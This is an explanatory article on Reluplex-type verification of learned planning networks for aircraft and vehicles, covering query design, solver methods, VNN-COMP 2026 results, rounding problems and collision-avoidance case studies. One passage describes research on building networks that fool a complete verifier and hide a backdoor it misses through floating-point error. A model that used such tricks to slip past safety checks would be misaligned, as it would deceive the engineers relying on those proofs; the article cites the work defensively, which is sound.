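# Which planning components of autonomous systems can be checked by Reluplex-type verification

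## What a planning module does and what a network verifier can ask of it

A planning module is the part of an autonomous aircraft, robot or vehicle that chooses a manoeuvre, a path or an action from an estimate of the situation. Engineers used to write these modules by hand and now often train a neural network to do some or all of the work. A trained network is hard to check because tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try, and a person can learn little from reading the network's weights. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that takes a trained network and a statement about its outputs, and either proves the statement for every input in a given range or returns an input for which it is false. The term "Reluplex-type verification" covers this algorithm and later tools that also return a proof or a counterexample.

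Reluplex-type tools can check some learned planning components. These tend to be small networks that take a few numbers as input, such as distances and speeds, and choose one of a few actions. Other networks are too large to check. Even a small network cannot be checked if nobody can state the requirement in terms of its inputs, or if the requirement concerns a whole journey and nobody has a usable model of how the surroundings respond. Many planners are not neural networks, so these tools do not apply to them.

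### From sensors to a plan

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving car as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces the car's own trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking. In this design, the planner reads quantities that have names and units. This matters for verification because people state safety requirements in the same quantities.

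Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into three layers: route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (follow, change lane, yield) and trajectory planning (where to be at each moment). Hand-written methods exist for all three. Route planners use search algorithms such as Dijkstra's or A* to find the shortest path on a map. Trajectory planners usually solve an optimisation problem, choosing the controls u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimise a total cost subject to the vehicle's dynamics x_{i+1} = g(x_i, u_i), limits on speed and steering, and the condition that every state x_i stays clear of obstacles. These hand-written planners compute each answer anew by search or optimisation, so they contain no trained network for a verifier to check.

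The second form of planning module is a small trained network that acts as a policy, a function from the current situation to an action. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on networks of this kind, which were designed for aircraft collision avoidance and had 300 neurons each. For road vehicles, according to Hu and colleagues, developers mostly confine learned planners to the upper layers, such as the choice of manoeuvre, and keep conventional methods for the lower layers as a safeguard. That division probably helps verification, because it is easier to write a requirement for a choice among a few manoeuvres than for a continuous path.

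In the third form, one large network replaces several stages of the chain. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to actuation with a single network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the outputs of such systems as steering and throttle commands, waypoints, whole trajectories, probability distributions over trajectories, and action tokens. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds models that express the action as text. Many of these networks keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene, but training shapes that structure, and no internal value has to equal a physical quantity such as the distance in metres to the car ahead, so the planner's inputs are in effect pixels.

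### The verification query

The networks that Reluplex handles are chains of simple arithmetic. If the vector V_{i−1} holds the values at one layer, the values at the next hidden layer are

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where training has set the weights W_i and the biases B_i, and ReLU(x) = max(0, x) acts on each entry separately. A ReLU is active when its x is positive and inactive otherwise. The final layer usually leaves the ReLU out and gives the outputs, for instance one score per action, with the vehicle taking the action that scores highest. (Some systems use the opposite convention and take the lowest.) As long as no ReLU switches state, the whole network is a linear function, and this is the property that the solvers exploit.

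A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the question as a definition:

the policy violates the requirement ⇔ there is an x in X with f(x) in Y.

If such an x exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, the requirement holds for every point of X, including the infinitely many that testing would miss.

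Take the requirement "with an obstacle under 40 m ahead and closing at 10 m/s or more, the score for braking exceeds the score for continuing". Let d be the distance in metres, c the closing speed in metres per second, and y_brake and y_continue the two scores. The query is then:

- X: 0 ≤ d ≤ 40 and 10 ≤ c ≤ 40
- Y: y_continue ≥ y_brake

Even this short translation requires decisions. The English sentence gives no maximum closing speed, so someone had to choose 40. The translation also counts a tie between the scores as a failure. Any other inputs to the network, such as the car's own speed or the gap in the next lane, need ranges too, and a range that is too wide may include situations that cannot occur.

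A toy network invented for illustration has a single ReLU, h = ReLU(4c − d), and the scores y_brake = h and y_continue = 5. At d = 20 m and c = 15 m/s, h is 40 and the car brakes. At d = 40 m and c = 10 m/s, h is 0 and the car continues, which violates the requirement. The failures form a triangle in one corner of X that covers about 0.26% of its area, so a hundred test situations drawn at random from X would miss it roughly three times in four. A verifier returns a point in the triangle. If training had produced 5c − d instead of 4c − d, h would be at least 10 throughout X, so the query would have no solution and the requirement would be proved.

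Verification tools share a format for such queries, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines its second version. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on inputs and outputs and leaves the network in a separate file, so engineers can verify the same network file that they deploy. The constraints apply to the numbers the network receives. If a network was trained on distances in metres divided by 200, an engineer has to write 40 m as 0.2, and in larger systems the translation is much harder than a division. People state requirements in the terms of the problem, whereas verifiers work on vectors of normalised numbers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), which documents the direct successor of Reluplex, calls this the embedding gap.

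It is also easy to write a query the wrong way round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification at this annual competition for verification tools describes the counterexample, not the desired behaviour. An engineer who writes down the safe outcome will read the verdict backwards. Experts make this mistake too. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the unsafe set, but in their first example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, they set Y to the condition that turning scores higher than going forward, which is the safe outcome.

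A verifier is sound if it never reports a false requirement as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Many tools are sound but not complete. They compute a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from X, then check whether it overlaps Y. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) surveys these tools. If the region does not overlap Y, the requirement holds. If it does, the overlap may contain only outputs the network cannot produce, so the tool has to refine the region or answer "unknown". The competition's scoring reflects users' priorities. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, give none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

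Proofs of soundness usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step. The verifier may round as well. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but acknowledged that their floating-point implementation did not guarantee soundness. Rounding hardly matters for a requirement that holds by a wide margin, but it might if the margin is very small.

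### One decision or many

The braking query is a one-decision property, meaning that it concerns only a single output of the network. A passenger cares about a closed-loop property, which is a requirement on the whole sequence of states that arises when the network's decisions change the world it then sees. If g gives the next state from the current state and the network's output, the sequence is s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t)), and the requirement is that no sequence starting in a given set of states ever reaches a collision. Tran and colleagues make the same distinction between requirements on a network's outputs and requirements on the states of the machine it controls.

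A policy can pass the one-decision test everywhere and still crash. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, decides every half second, and can brake at 6 m/s². At 45 m the test does not yet require braking, and the network continues at the same speed. Half a second later the obstacle is 30 m away and the network brakes, as required. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, so the car crashes even though every decision passed, because the test requires braking too late.

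A simple repair here is to require braking whenever d is at most c²/12 + c/2, the stopping distance plus the distance covered before the next decision. That boundary is curved, so if the verifier accepts only linear constraints, the engineer has to approximate it with straight segments, which is tedious but feasible. But the formula comes from a model of the environment that includes the brakes, the decision interval and a stationary obstacle. Such a formula is much harder to derive when the obstacle is a lorry that may itself brake or swerve.

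Such a crash can also happen without a wrong threshold, because a policy's decisions affect which situations it meets later. Engineers often verify a policy on small neighbourhoods around expected states, and a run of slightly poor decisions, each within its permitted margin, can carry the vehicle to a state outside all of them. Guan and colleagues describe the same problem in driving networks trained to imitate people: once the car strays from what the human driver would have done, it enters states that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound until it leaves the route or collides.

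Marzari and colleagues sort methods for verifying reinforcement learning policies, which are networks trained by trial and reward, along three axes. The first is whether the method gives a formal proof or a probability. The second is temporal scope, meaning whether the method examines one evaluation of the policy (step-wise) or whole trajectories (multi-step). The third is the strength of the guarantee, for instance sound only, or sound and complete. Nearly all the formal methods in their table are step-wise, including Marabou. The one exception certifies a learned Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory and so shows that the system settles down. They also find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which makes claims about it hard to compare.

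The survey also covers a harder problem, finding all the inputs in X that lead to a forbidden output instead of just one. Solving it shows an engineer where a policy fails, but an exact solution can take much longer to compute than an approximate one. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VCAS, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds to recover about 90% of the failing region, with an error of 0.06%.

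Some closed-loop questions can still be checked. Wu and colleagues explain how to turn a question about k decisions into an ordinary query by putting k copies of the network into it and adding constraints that tie the state and action at each step to the state at the next. The query grows with k, and the constraints have to describe the environment in a form the solver accepts. Alternatively, a tool can compute the reachable set, all the states the system can get into, one time step after another. Each step adds some overestimate, so over a long horizon the set may grow to include collisions that could never happen. Some requirements can't be expressed as a constraint on a single output and need a richer language. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two rooms again and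 again, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and at some point reach the break room.

### Five conditions

A planning component is within reach of Reluplex-type verification when all of the following hold.

1. The component is a fixed network built from operations the solver supports. This rules out search and optimisation, and also a network that goes on learning in service, because a proof about last week's weights says nothing about today's. The list of supported operations has grown: Marabou began with ReLU and maximum, and its second version handles more than ten kinds of non-linear function.

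2. Its inputs are few, or a few numbers can describe them. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) treats controllers made of several fully connected layers as relatively straightforward to verify, and puts systems that steer by camera in a class of their own. An image has too many pixels to allow each one a free range, although a single number, such as a change in brightness, can sometimes describe the variation of interest.

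3. Somebody can write the requirement as constraints on inputs and outputs. "Brake for a close obstacle" passes if distance is an input. "Brake for a pedestrian" fails if the input is an image, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian.

4. The solver can settle the query in the time available. Katz and colleagues showed the problem to be NP-complete, so in the worst case the work is likely to grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Verification happens before deployment, and a run of several hours may be perfectly acceptable. A developer who retrains the network every week has to pay that price every week.

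5. The requirement concerns one decision, or a usable model of the environment exists. "Usable" means accurate enough for the proof to carry over to the real vehicle and simple enough for a solver to work with, and those two demands pull against each other. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the open challenges for learned policies.

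## How Reluplex answers a query and how far its successors reach

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, a network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check it quickly. But nobody knows the right states in advance, and each ReLU doubles the number of combinations. A single collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try one by one. Reluplex postpones fixing the states and in practice doesn't have to fix most of them.

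### A braking margin with two ReLUs

Suppose a small network reads the gap g to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second, and outputs a braking margin s:

d = 2v − g

s = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 10) + 1

The inputs range over 0 ≤ g ≤ 40 and 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, and s must always be positive. The verification query is therefore whether any input in these ranges gives s ≤ 0.

Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, finds a range for each value, layer by layer. Here d lies between −20 and 60, so ReLU(d) lies in [0, 60] and ReLU(d − 10) in [0, 50]. Combining the two ranges gives s in [−49, 61], which is too wide to prove anything because it allows ReLU(d) = 0 together with ReLU(d − 10) = 50, and no single value of d produces both.

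Case splits exclude such combinations:

- If d ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and s = 1.
- If 0 ≤ d ≤ 10, only the first is active and s = d + 1, which lies between 1 and 11.
- If d ≥ 10, both are active and s = d − (d − 10) + 1 = 11.

The fourth pattern is impossible because d would have to be below 0 and above 10 at once. So s is never less than 1, which proves the requirement. A stronger requirement, that s is at least 5, is false because when g = 40 and v = 10, d is −20 and s is 1.

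### Repairing first and splitting later

Simplex keeps a list of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. It can change any variable on the right-hand side and recompute those on the left, so the equations stay true, though some variables may be temporarily outside their bounds. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps it with a right-hand variable from the same equation whose bounds allow it to move in the direction needed. After this swap, called a pivot, simplex can change the out-of-bounds variable directly. If the equation has no such right-hand variable, the constraints have no solution.

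Katz and colleagues added a second kind of temporary violation. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to break the ReLU relation. It repairs bounds first, then picks a ReLU whose relation is broken and changes one of its variables to match the other. That may push another variable out of bounds, which requires another repair. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only once it has repaired it five times, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment.

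A simplified run on the braking network searches for a counterexample to "s is at least 5", here an input with s ≤ 4.9. The two ReLUs take inputs p = d and q = d − 10 and produce outputs P and Q. The equations are p = 2v − g, q = 2v − g − 10 and s = P − Q + 1.

1. Start with g = 0, v = 10 and P = Q = 0. Then p = 20, q = 10 and s = 1. All equations and bounds hold, but both ReLUs are wrong, since ReLU(20) is 20 and ReLU(10) is 10.
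2. Repair the first ReLU by lowering p to 0. Since p is on the left of its equation, a pivot first rewrites the equation as g = 2v − p. Setting p to 0 then moves g to 20 and q to −10.
3. Now ReLU(0) = 0 and ReLU(−10) = 0, so both pairs agree. The margin s is still 1, and g = 20, v = 10 is a counterexample.

The search needed no split. If Reluplex had instead raised P to 20 in step 2, s would have risen to 21, exceeding its bound, and the repairs would have continued.

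Proving that no counterexample exists usually requires splits, and tighter bounds reduce their number. For an equation x = Σ cⱼxⱼ, the smallest possible x is calculated from the lower bounds of the variables with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of those with negative ones. If the lower bound on a ReLU's input is positive, the ReLU is always active and needs no split. In the braking network, assuming d ≤ 0 for the first ReLU makes d − 10 negative, so the second ReLU is inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

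The Reluplex paper compares the method with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about two collision-avoidance networks. Within the four-hour limit, two of the SMT solvers answered no queries, the other two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Gurobi was fast when it could solve a query without splitting it into cases, and ran out of time otherwise. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison tests how well the tools find solutions but not how well they prove that none exist.

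### What NP-completeness implies

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues has two parts. A claimed counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. Finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". A network can evaluate such a clause with one ReLU. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

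1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all of them hold. A method that answered every verification query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

The published proof has a gap. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must exclude every value except 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 also meets that condition. Requiring x − 2·ReLU(x − ½) to equal zero fixes this with one ReLU, because on the interval from 0 to 1 the expression is zero only at the two ends. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*,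 and the result still holds.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size, so it is a poor guide to how long any particular query will take. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 queries built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools answered all 100, with a limit of roughly 100 seconds per query. For developers, this makes verification time hard to predict. If one version of a planner takes ten minutes to verify, a retrained version of the same size may take ten minutes or several days.

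### Tighter bounds and many branches at once

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but Wu and colleagues describe a tool that has since replaced the original search. Its default method, DeepSoI, sums the current assignment's violations of the ReLU relations and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the ReLU that most influences the total is a good one to split. Marabou also propagates bounds through the whole network at every step of the search and passes them back to the solver. When it divides work among processors, it splits the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as many small planning networks do, and splits on ReLUs if it has more.

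According to Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, most modern verifiers use this combination of case splitting and bound propagation, called branch and bound. The search forms a tree whose root is the original query. At each node, the verifier computes bounds. If the bounds rule out every forbidden output, it closes the branch. If it finds a real counterexample, it stops. Otherwise, it splits on another ReLU and continues with the two resulting cases. The requirement holds if every branch is closed.

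Better bounds close branches earlier. For the braking network, separate intervals gave −49 as the lowest possible margin. A better method bounds each ReLU with a straight line in d, so that parts of the two terms can cancel. For d between −20 and 60, ReLU(d − 10) never exceeds ⅝(d + 20), and ReLU(d) is never less than αd for any α between 0 and 1. This gives

s ≥ αd − ⅝(d + 20) + 1.

With α = 0, the lowest value is again −49. With α = ⅝, the terms in d cancel and the lowest value rises to −11.5, which is much tighter but still doesn't prove the property. One split on the sign of d completes the proof. If d ≤ 0, s is 1. If d ≥ 0, ReLU(d) equals d and ReLU(d − 10) is at most ⅚d, so s is at least d/6 + 1, which is at least 1. With separate intervals, the same proof needs two splits.

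The verifier α,β-CROWN takes a similar approach, automatically adjusting slopes such as α to get the tightest bounds. Its β part carries the assumptions made by earlier splits into the bound calculation. This matters in the example because, without the assumption d ≥ 0, d/6 + 1 could fall to about −2.3 over the original input ranges. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many branches at once. Simplex pivots are harder to speed up this way because each one depends on the result of the last.

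Engineers usually run several queries on a network. For example, they might narrow an input range step by step to find where a requirement starts to hold. Elsaleh and colleagues extended Marabou to save the combinations of ReLU states it has proved impossible and reuse them in later queries, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Reuse is sound only if the later query uses the same network and its input and output sets lie within those of the earlier query.

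### VNN-COMP 2026

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, with settings chosen by each tool's developers. The main track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the maximum score in 2026 was 2,400.

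| Tool | Place | Score | Instances solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Marabou came second in 2023 and was the best tool that ran without a graphics processor, but it does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. Vibecheck, a new tool, solved almost as many instances as the winner. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. NeuralSAT would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT, without the penalties for its wrong answers.

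SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then makes one attempt at a proof with bound propagation and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The lack of splitting probably accounts for most of the gap in proofs. A developer can therefore use simple tools to find many faults, but usually needs a more sophisticated one to get a proof.

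α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances overall, but this figure is hard to interpret. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers. The time limits averaged about 140 seconds, whereas someone certifying an aircraft component could wait for days. Some benchmarks also deliberately leave out easy instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and for at least three of them it removed instances that a basic version of its own method could prove.

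The 2026 competition was also the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. The old version of the format had no precise syntax, so each tool read the files in its own way. It also could not express a requirement that compares two runs of a network, such as "at the same closing speed, a smaller gap never lowers the braking margin". Developers sometimes worked around its limits by building part of the requirement into the network. The new version has a formal grammar and allows several networks and non-linear arithmetic in one query. Four benchmarks in the secondary track, including one on cruise control, were available only in the new format, and α,β-CROWN solved all 200 of their instances.

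### Why parameter count is a poor guide

A parameter is a number that training sets, and people usually describe a network's size by how many it has. The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues show how little that number says about verification:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
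| Synthetic lattice networks (TLLVerifyBench) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Very large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was not hard to verify, but α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

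The number of inputs is a better guide. Six of the 24 main benchmarks use networks with two to six inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 390 of their 391 instances. Ten benchmarks use more than 2,500 inputs, and it solved 926 of their 1,105 instances, or 84%. With two inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small squares and check each separately. With 3,000 inputs, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces. Part of the gap arises because several of the image benchmarks use instances selected to be hard, so the figures exaggerate the effect of input count. Still, they suggest that a planner that takes a handful of distances and speeds as input is much easier to verify than one that takes an image.

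Verification time also depends on the width of the input set. Some VGGNet16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves the verifier a very small set to cover. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on one collision-avoidance network by asking whether its advice stayed the same when every input moved by at most δ from a chosen point. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. At another point, a wider range made the query easier because it contained a counterexample. Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same for δ = 0.025, but 24 seconds to find a violation for δ = 0.05.

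Wide ranges take more computation mainly because they leave more ReLUs undecided. In the braking example, restricting the gap to 10 m or less makes d at least 10, so both ReLUs are active throughout and the proof needs no split. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the same effect with networks rewritten to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. The rewriting makes verification harder without changing whether the requirement holds. The verifiers PyRAT and Bright solved 78% and 68% of the benchmark's instances, which include both original and rewritten networks. Both solved at least 96% of the collision-avoidance instances, but the two sets of queries are not matched.

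Training affects how many ReLUs remain undecided, so developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test on image classifiers trained with verification in mind, using 10,000 queries per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Verification timed out on 6.6% of the queries for a network trained to resist pixel changes of 2/255 of the full brightness range, and on 14.3% for a wider version of it. For networks trained to resist changes of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3%, even though their input sets were larger. But these networks classified only about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others. A planner trained to be easy to verify may well perform worse too.

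### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

A deployed network often uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Suppose the last layer of the braking network adds 100,000,000 to the margin and then subtracts it. This changes nothing over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so a margin of 1 comes out as 0. The proof that s is always positive is still correct over the real numbers, but the deployed network violates the requirement.

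Researchers have exploited this gap. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) describes networks built so that their true behaviour differs radically from what a leading verifier computes, and shows how to hide a backdoor that the verifier would miss. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports inputs to an ordinary trained network that violate requirements a complete verifier had reported as proved. An honest developer is unlikely to add and subtract 100,000,000 by accident, but someone who receives a network from an outside supplier can't assume that a proof over real numbers rules out sabotage.

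Rounding errors in the verifier are a separate problem. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large query can need millions of pivots. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. This makes mistakes less likely. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They do not make that claim for graphics processors, which account for much of modern verifiers' speed.

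A solver can also output its proof as a certificate for another program to check. Marabou does this for requirements it reports as proved, and Wu and colleagues explain the format. The certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search, and for each closed branch it lists multipliers that combine the equations into an obvious contradiction. In the branch of the braking example where both ReLUs are active, the equations are s = P − Q + 1, P = d and Q = d − 10. Adding the second to the first and subtracting the third gives s = 11, which contradicts the query's s ≤ 0. A checker only has to do this addition, so it can be much simpler than the solver and can use exact arithmetic.

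In 2024, Marabou's certificates did not yet work with some of its features, including parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still in development. The certificates also don't account for rounding errors in the deployed network, because the equations describe the network over real numbers. To account for these errors, an engineer needs a bound on the network's rounding error and a proof that the requirement holds by more than that bound.

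Rounding also makes it hard to judge the verification competition VNN-COMP. Before 2026, it accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a counterexample that existed only because of the tolerance. Under the new rule, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output is exactly in the forbidden set, the counterexample counts and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses the set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict still depends on how that program rounds.

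The rule covers only counterexamples. The organisers do not check proofs, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch such errors, one built from 3-SAT problems with known answers and one with counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. On the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty and NeuralSAT received eight. The vision-transformer benchmark has no such protection, because its designers removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances there, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its vision-transformer result may be correct, but the competition provides no way to confirm it. The organisers say that in the long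 term they want to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

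## Aircraft collision avoidance over a whole encounter

An encounter between two aircraft can last more than a minute, and a collision-avoidance network may change its advice every second. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories at a time: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten requirements for the networks of an early prototype and proved several of them, but each requirement concerns a single advisory. For example, one requires a turn whenever the intruder (the other aircraft) is directly ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such requirements sanity checks, which do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500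 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. To rule one out, the verification query must also describe how both aircraft move.

### What the query has to include

Vertical motion is easy to add. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft that carries the system, its value one second later is

h′ = h + v_int − v_own + ½(a_int − a_own),

where v and a are the vertical speeds and accelerations. This is linear, so a Reluplex-type solver can take it as it stands. Turning flight is harder. An aircraft that flies at speed v and turns through u radians in one second moves forward by v·sin(u)/u and sideways by v·(1 − cos u)/u. The network needs the result as a distance and an angle, which brings in a square root and an arctangent. An engineer has to enclose all these curves between straight lines before a linear solver can use them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees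 for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions an alternative, in which a second network imitates the equations of motion and the verifier treats the two networks as one. The proof then covers real aircraft only if someone also bounds the second network's error.

An advisory allows a range of turn rates. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model of horizontal avoidance, a weak left turn means any rate between 1 and 2 degrees per second, "clear of conflict" allows any rate up to 1.5 degrees per second either way, and the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second. The query needs new variables for these rates at every decision. If the pilot or autopilot reacts late, the query must also represent advisories that the aircraft is not yet following. The ACAS Xu prototype also switches among 45 networks, depending on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.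 With five possible advisories, ten decisions allow 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) advisory sequences.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so ten decisions put 3,000 ReLUs into one query, and the 60 decisions in a minute put in 18,000. As a rule of thumb, Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, estimate that a network with N ReLUs and k inputs has about Nᵏ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur, far fewer than 2ᴺ. Even by this estimate, with five inputs, ten times as many ReLUs means 100,000 times as many patterns.

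### Turning an encounter back into single decisions

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues moved the reasoning about time out of the query and into the requirement. They did this for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that issues nine kinds of advisory about climbing and descending. VerticalCAS uses nine networks of 270 ReLUs, one for each possible previous advisory.

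The derivation starts from the path of an aircraft that obeys. Suppose an advisory demands a climb rate of at least w, and the aircraft climbs at v and accelerates at a until it complies. After t seconds it has gained

½at² + vt, as long as t < (w − v)/a,

wt − (w − v)²/(2a), from then on.

An aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and accelerates at a quarter of gravity gains 86 feet in five seconds and 111 feet in six. If an intruder is flying level at the aircraft's starting altitude, the advisory is therefore safe six seconds before the two lose horizontal separation, but not five seconds before.

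This test is too strict, because the system can change its advice a second later. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the aircraft follows it for one second in the worst way it permits, the strongest available reversal or strengthening still prevents a collision. If an encounter starts in a safeable state and the network always picks a safeable advisory, another will be available at every later decision in the encounter. The closed-loop property therefore reduces to a requirement on each decision, that the network never choose an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had derived the regions where advisories are safeable in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2017), to verify a policy stored as a lookup table.

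Reluplex cannot use the regions directly, because their edges are parabolas that shift with the climb rate. Julian and colleagues divided the climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and replaced each parabola with straight segments, always overestimating the unsafe region. They then cut the result into thin slices of time, each with one straight upper edge and one straight lower edge, so that Reluplex could check each slice as an ordinary query.

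Reluplex answered the 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine threads, or about 8.5 seconds of thread time per query. It found counterexamples for 3,957 queries (9.4%). In two thirds of these, the network advised "clear of conflict" when a manoeuvre was needed.

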